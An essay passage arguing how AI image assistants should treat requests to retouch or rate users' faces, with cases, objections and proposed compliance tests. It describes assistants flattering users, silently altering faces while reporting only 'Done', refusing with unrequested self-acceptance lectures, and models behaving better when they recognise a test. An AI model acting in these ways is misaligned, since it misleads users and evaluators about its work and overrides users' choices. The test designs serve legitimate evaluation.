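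The other clash is over pointing out flaws the user hasn't mentioned. Mowshowitz reports that the model should check with users when it sees a new opportunity they might want. This is good advice for planning a trip, but with a portrait it could lead the assistant to ask, "Would you like me to slim your jaw as well?" The older version also told the assistant to assume that its users' long-term goals include "self-improvement", which makes sense for an essay but is a poor assumption when editing someone's face.

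In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of rules in the constitution it uses to train Claude. According to the article's summary, Anthropic wants Claude to "speak frankly and from a place of genuine care" and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. That fits the rule on honest assessments and leaves adults free to choose their own edits. The summary contains nothing specific about altering photographs of people, so Claude would have to work out how to handle such edits from general principles.

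Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can be more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. A strict rule against changing a face unless asked suits an image editor, because software can check whether the editor followed it. But the right answer to a frightened person who asks whether she is ugly depends on who she is and why she is asking, and no rule could list all the cases.

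Google's rules for face retouching are the most specific. Users must be able to see whether retouching is on, and Modi promised them information about what each setting changes in the image. But these rules are for a camera with a few sliders and don't cover an assistant that redraws whole pictures or answers questions about the person in them.

### Four requests

Suppose a user sends a photo of herself and asks the assistant to "make me look good for a job application." A good response brightens the picture, crops it to head and shoulders, replaces the unmade bed behind her with a plain background and leaves her face alone. The assistant then lists those changes in a sentence and adds that it hasn't retouched her face but can if she tells it what to change. A bad response slims her cheeks, whitens her teeth, lightens her skin a little and presents the result as her "professional look".

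She asked to look "good for a job application", which usually means tidy and well lit, and is a poor basis for guessing that she wants different cheekbones. A prettier face might well help her, since people who rated filtered faces thought them more intelligent, but an employer will use the picture to make a decision and will meet her if it goes well. If she asks the assistant to remove a spot, it should do so, because the spot will be gone in a week and she could have covered it with make-up. If she asks for a narrower jaw, the assistant can mention once that the interviewer will see her real one, then do as she asks.

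An assistant's memory of earlier conversations could cause problems when it edits images. Suppose a user said last month that she hates her nose and now wants her job photograph edited. The new Model Spec includes a similar case, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks for help with a message to colleagues. According to KIberblick, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Likewise, the private remark about the nose shouldn't affect the job photograph.

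A user who asks an assistant to "fix my nose" could mean at least three things. A close-up lens may have enlarged her nose, a shadow may have fallen across it, or she may want a different nose. The assistant should ask which she means unless the picture makes it obvious. If the lens caused the problem, the assistant can correct the distortion or suggest taking a new picture from about a metre and a half away, which would solve most of it without editing. If she wants a smaller nose, the assistant should make it smaller by an amount she can adjust, describe the change as "narrower" or "shorter", and keep the original picture.

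When an adult asks an assistant to "fix" her nose in a photo, two bad responses are tempting. The assistant could refuse and write a short paragraph about self-acceptance, which implies that it knows better than she does what she may do with her own picture. It could also give her a standard small nose, call it "fixed" and offer to edit her chin next. Although she used the word "fix", the assistant has no reason to agree that her nose needed fixing.

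For a user under 18, the assistant should correct the lens distortion but not reshape the nose, even if an AI editor falls outside the filter definition in Meta's settlement. An adult who makes the same request every night is a harder case. Her requests might be a sign of body dysmorphic disorder, which an assistant can't diagnose, or she might be choosing a picture for a book jacket. The assistant could reasonably ask her once, kindly, how she is feeling about it.

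Suppose a user sends a photograph of herself and asks, "Am I ugly?" "Not at all, you're stunning!" is a bad response. If the assistant would write that to anybody, she learns nothing from it, and she may well know that. A score of four out of ten with a list of the features that lowered it is also bad, because it gives a false impression of precision even though it looks honest. People disagree about faces, so no single number is the truth about hers. Gulati and colleagues needed at least 25 people's ratings for each photograph to get a stable score.

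When a user asks the assistant to rate her looks from a selfie, a good response explains that it doesn't rate anyone's looks and that one selfie is poor evidence anyway, then asks what prompted the question. Someone may have been cruel to her that afternoon, or she may be choosing a dating photo. If she is choosing a photo, the assistant can give frank help, such as telling her that the second picture is sharper and she looks more relaxed in it. If she seems to be in danger, getting her help comes first.

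The assistant should give everyone this answer. If it reassured people it found attractive and declined to rate the rest, a refusal would reveal that it found the user unattractive. In the 2025 version, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to confidential instructions. A model that won't reveal whether its instructions contain a certain word should refuse whether or not the word is there, so that users can't infer the answer from the refusal.

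Telling her that there is no reliable verdict to give follows the rule on honest assessments, because it is true. OpenAI took a similar approach to a user who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him. The assistant shouldn't promise that she will, but should admit that it can't predict this and offer to help him think about what to do. No experiment has tested which reply leaves people who ask about their looks better off, so this answer rests on argument.

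Suppose a user asks an assistant to remove the stranger behind her in a photo. The editor takes him out and fills in the wall, but it also smooths her skin and removes her freckles. Returning the picture with only the word "Done" would be a bad response, because she will check that the stranger is gone and won't think to check her freckles. She may send the picture to her mother, use it for years and come to think of it as how she looked that summer.

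When a user asks an assistant to remove a stranger from her photo, a good assistant does so and copies the user's original face back over any version the software drew. If the stranger's hand was on her shoulder and the software had to invent part of her sleeve, the assistant tells her. If it can't keep her face unchanged, it tells her before she saves the picture and lets her decide whether the edit is worth it.

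### Three objections

Most of the rules are not paternalistic, because they restrict the assistant and its provider, not the user. An adult can still have her nose reshaped however she likes in her own selfies, as long as she asks for it. The rule for minors is paternalistic, but few people think that paternalism towards a 13-year-old is wrong in itself.

The objection has more force against the small remarks, such as the reminder that an interviewer will see her real jaw. One such remark is useful, but five would be nagging. In the 2025 version, OpenAI sensibly tells the assistant to mention a concern briefly in such cases and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also argues more generally against having its models overrule people, because training them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company would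 make a similar judgment about beauty if it refused to make noses smaller, or if it shrank them unasked.

A user can also ask for encouragement rather than an assessment. If she writes that she is nervous about a date and wants cheering up, the assistant is free to be warm without pretending to have judged her.

**Some users will probably switch to a more flattering product.** After one conversation in the live-chat experiment, people rated themselves 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that approved of them. This doesn't mean that 13% of customers would leave, but it suggests that an honest company could lose some users.

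Some of these rules would lose a company more business than others. Neutral names and a button for the original are unlikely to drive anyone away. A phone maker that bans unrequested smoothing might lose some customers who would have liked the result without knowing why, though it could win most of them back by asking about smoothing during setup. Honest assessments would lose the most business. A company can reduce that loss by adapting its tone to the user without changing the substance. OpenAI's new Spec already allows this, since it drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets models adapt to what people prefer. Two students with the same weak essay can get a gentle reply and a brisk one, as long as both learn that the argument fails on the second page.

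If only one company follows these rules, it may lose users to competitors that don't, and its honesty won't protect the users who leave. This is a good argument for shared standards, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong, because a product's popularity doesn't justify dishonesty.

An assistant can't know what serves a user, and that is the best reason to have rules of this kind. It only has to know what a user asked for to leave her face alone, describe an edit accurately or keep the original. An assistant that smoothed her skin because it predicted she would be happier would need to know much more. It would also be privately deciding what she really wants, which OpenAI warns against.

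The objection does count against the stricter settings for minors, because a nose-editing tool wouldn't harm some 17-year-olds. But a company setting a rule for millions of teenagers has to go by the likely effect on the group, which is a reason to measure that effect and relax the setting if it protects nobody.

### How to test compliance

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Published rules are therefore weak evidence of what an assistant does, but outsiders can test most of these rules by giving the assistant a request and examining the result.

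To look for unrequested reshaping, testers could ask the editor to change only the background in 400 varied portraits, then use face-mesh software to measure each face before and after. Suppose they want to know about noses. For each portrait they divide the width of the nose by the distance between the eyes, so that zooming or cropping doesn't matter, and calculate the change:

$$c=\frac{\text{relative nose width after}}{\text{relative nose width before}}-1$$

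In any one picture, a change of half a per cent would be invisible and well within the software's measuring error. Averaging makes it detectable. If $c$ varies between portraits with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error of the average over 400 portraits is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{400}}=0.15 \text{ percentage points}$$

An average shrinkage of 0.5% would then be more than three standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance. The testers should also replace the backgrounds of some portraits by hand, leaving every pixel of the face unchanged. If noses seem to shrink in those pictures too, the measuring software is wrong.

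If the editor narrows women's noses and widens men's, the changes could cancel out in an average, so the testers should report the groups separately. They also need a different measure for skin, because smoothing doesn't move any points. They could measure how much neighbouring pixels on the cheek differ before and after the edit, and check whether the cheek has become lighter. The test is simpler for an editor that copies the original face back, since the face should match the original almost exactly.

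A few hundred tests without a fault would be reassuring but not conclusive. If an editor makes no unrequested change in 500 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/500$, or 0.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At ten million edits a day, up to 60,000 faces a day could be altered without the user asking. Testers would need far more portraits to rule out a rare fault, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the company updates the model.

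An assistant's comments are harder to measure than its edits, but testers can still check them. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the facts in a reply to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it. Testers could send the same two photographs many times and ask which is sharper and better lit, with the user claiming to prefer the first in half the trials and the second in the rest. An assistant that changes its choice to match is flattering the user. The test works even if people can't agree which photograph is better. To check whether an assistant proposes flaws, testers could send portraits with a neutral request, such as "make this black and white", and count the replies that mention a feature the user hadn't raised.

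To test how the assistant answers "am I ugly?", the testers could give it photos of faces that many people have already rated, then show strangers only its replies. If the strangers can guess better than chance which replies went to people with lower-rated faces, the assistant is giving a verdict on their looks, even if its wording is tactful.

A model might behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's new Spec partly addresses this. According to Mowshowitz, it requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. The rule may not always work, so testers should use ordinary holiday pictures and spelling mistakes rather than a neat series of passport photographs.

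Outsiders can't easily run the last check, which measures how people feel after months of use. They can recruit volunteers, but only the company can withhold a feature from a random share of its customers and follow up with hundreds of thousands of them. The public will learn from such a study only if the company shares the results.
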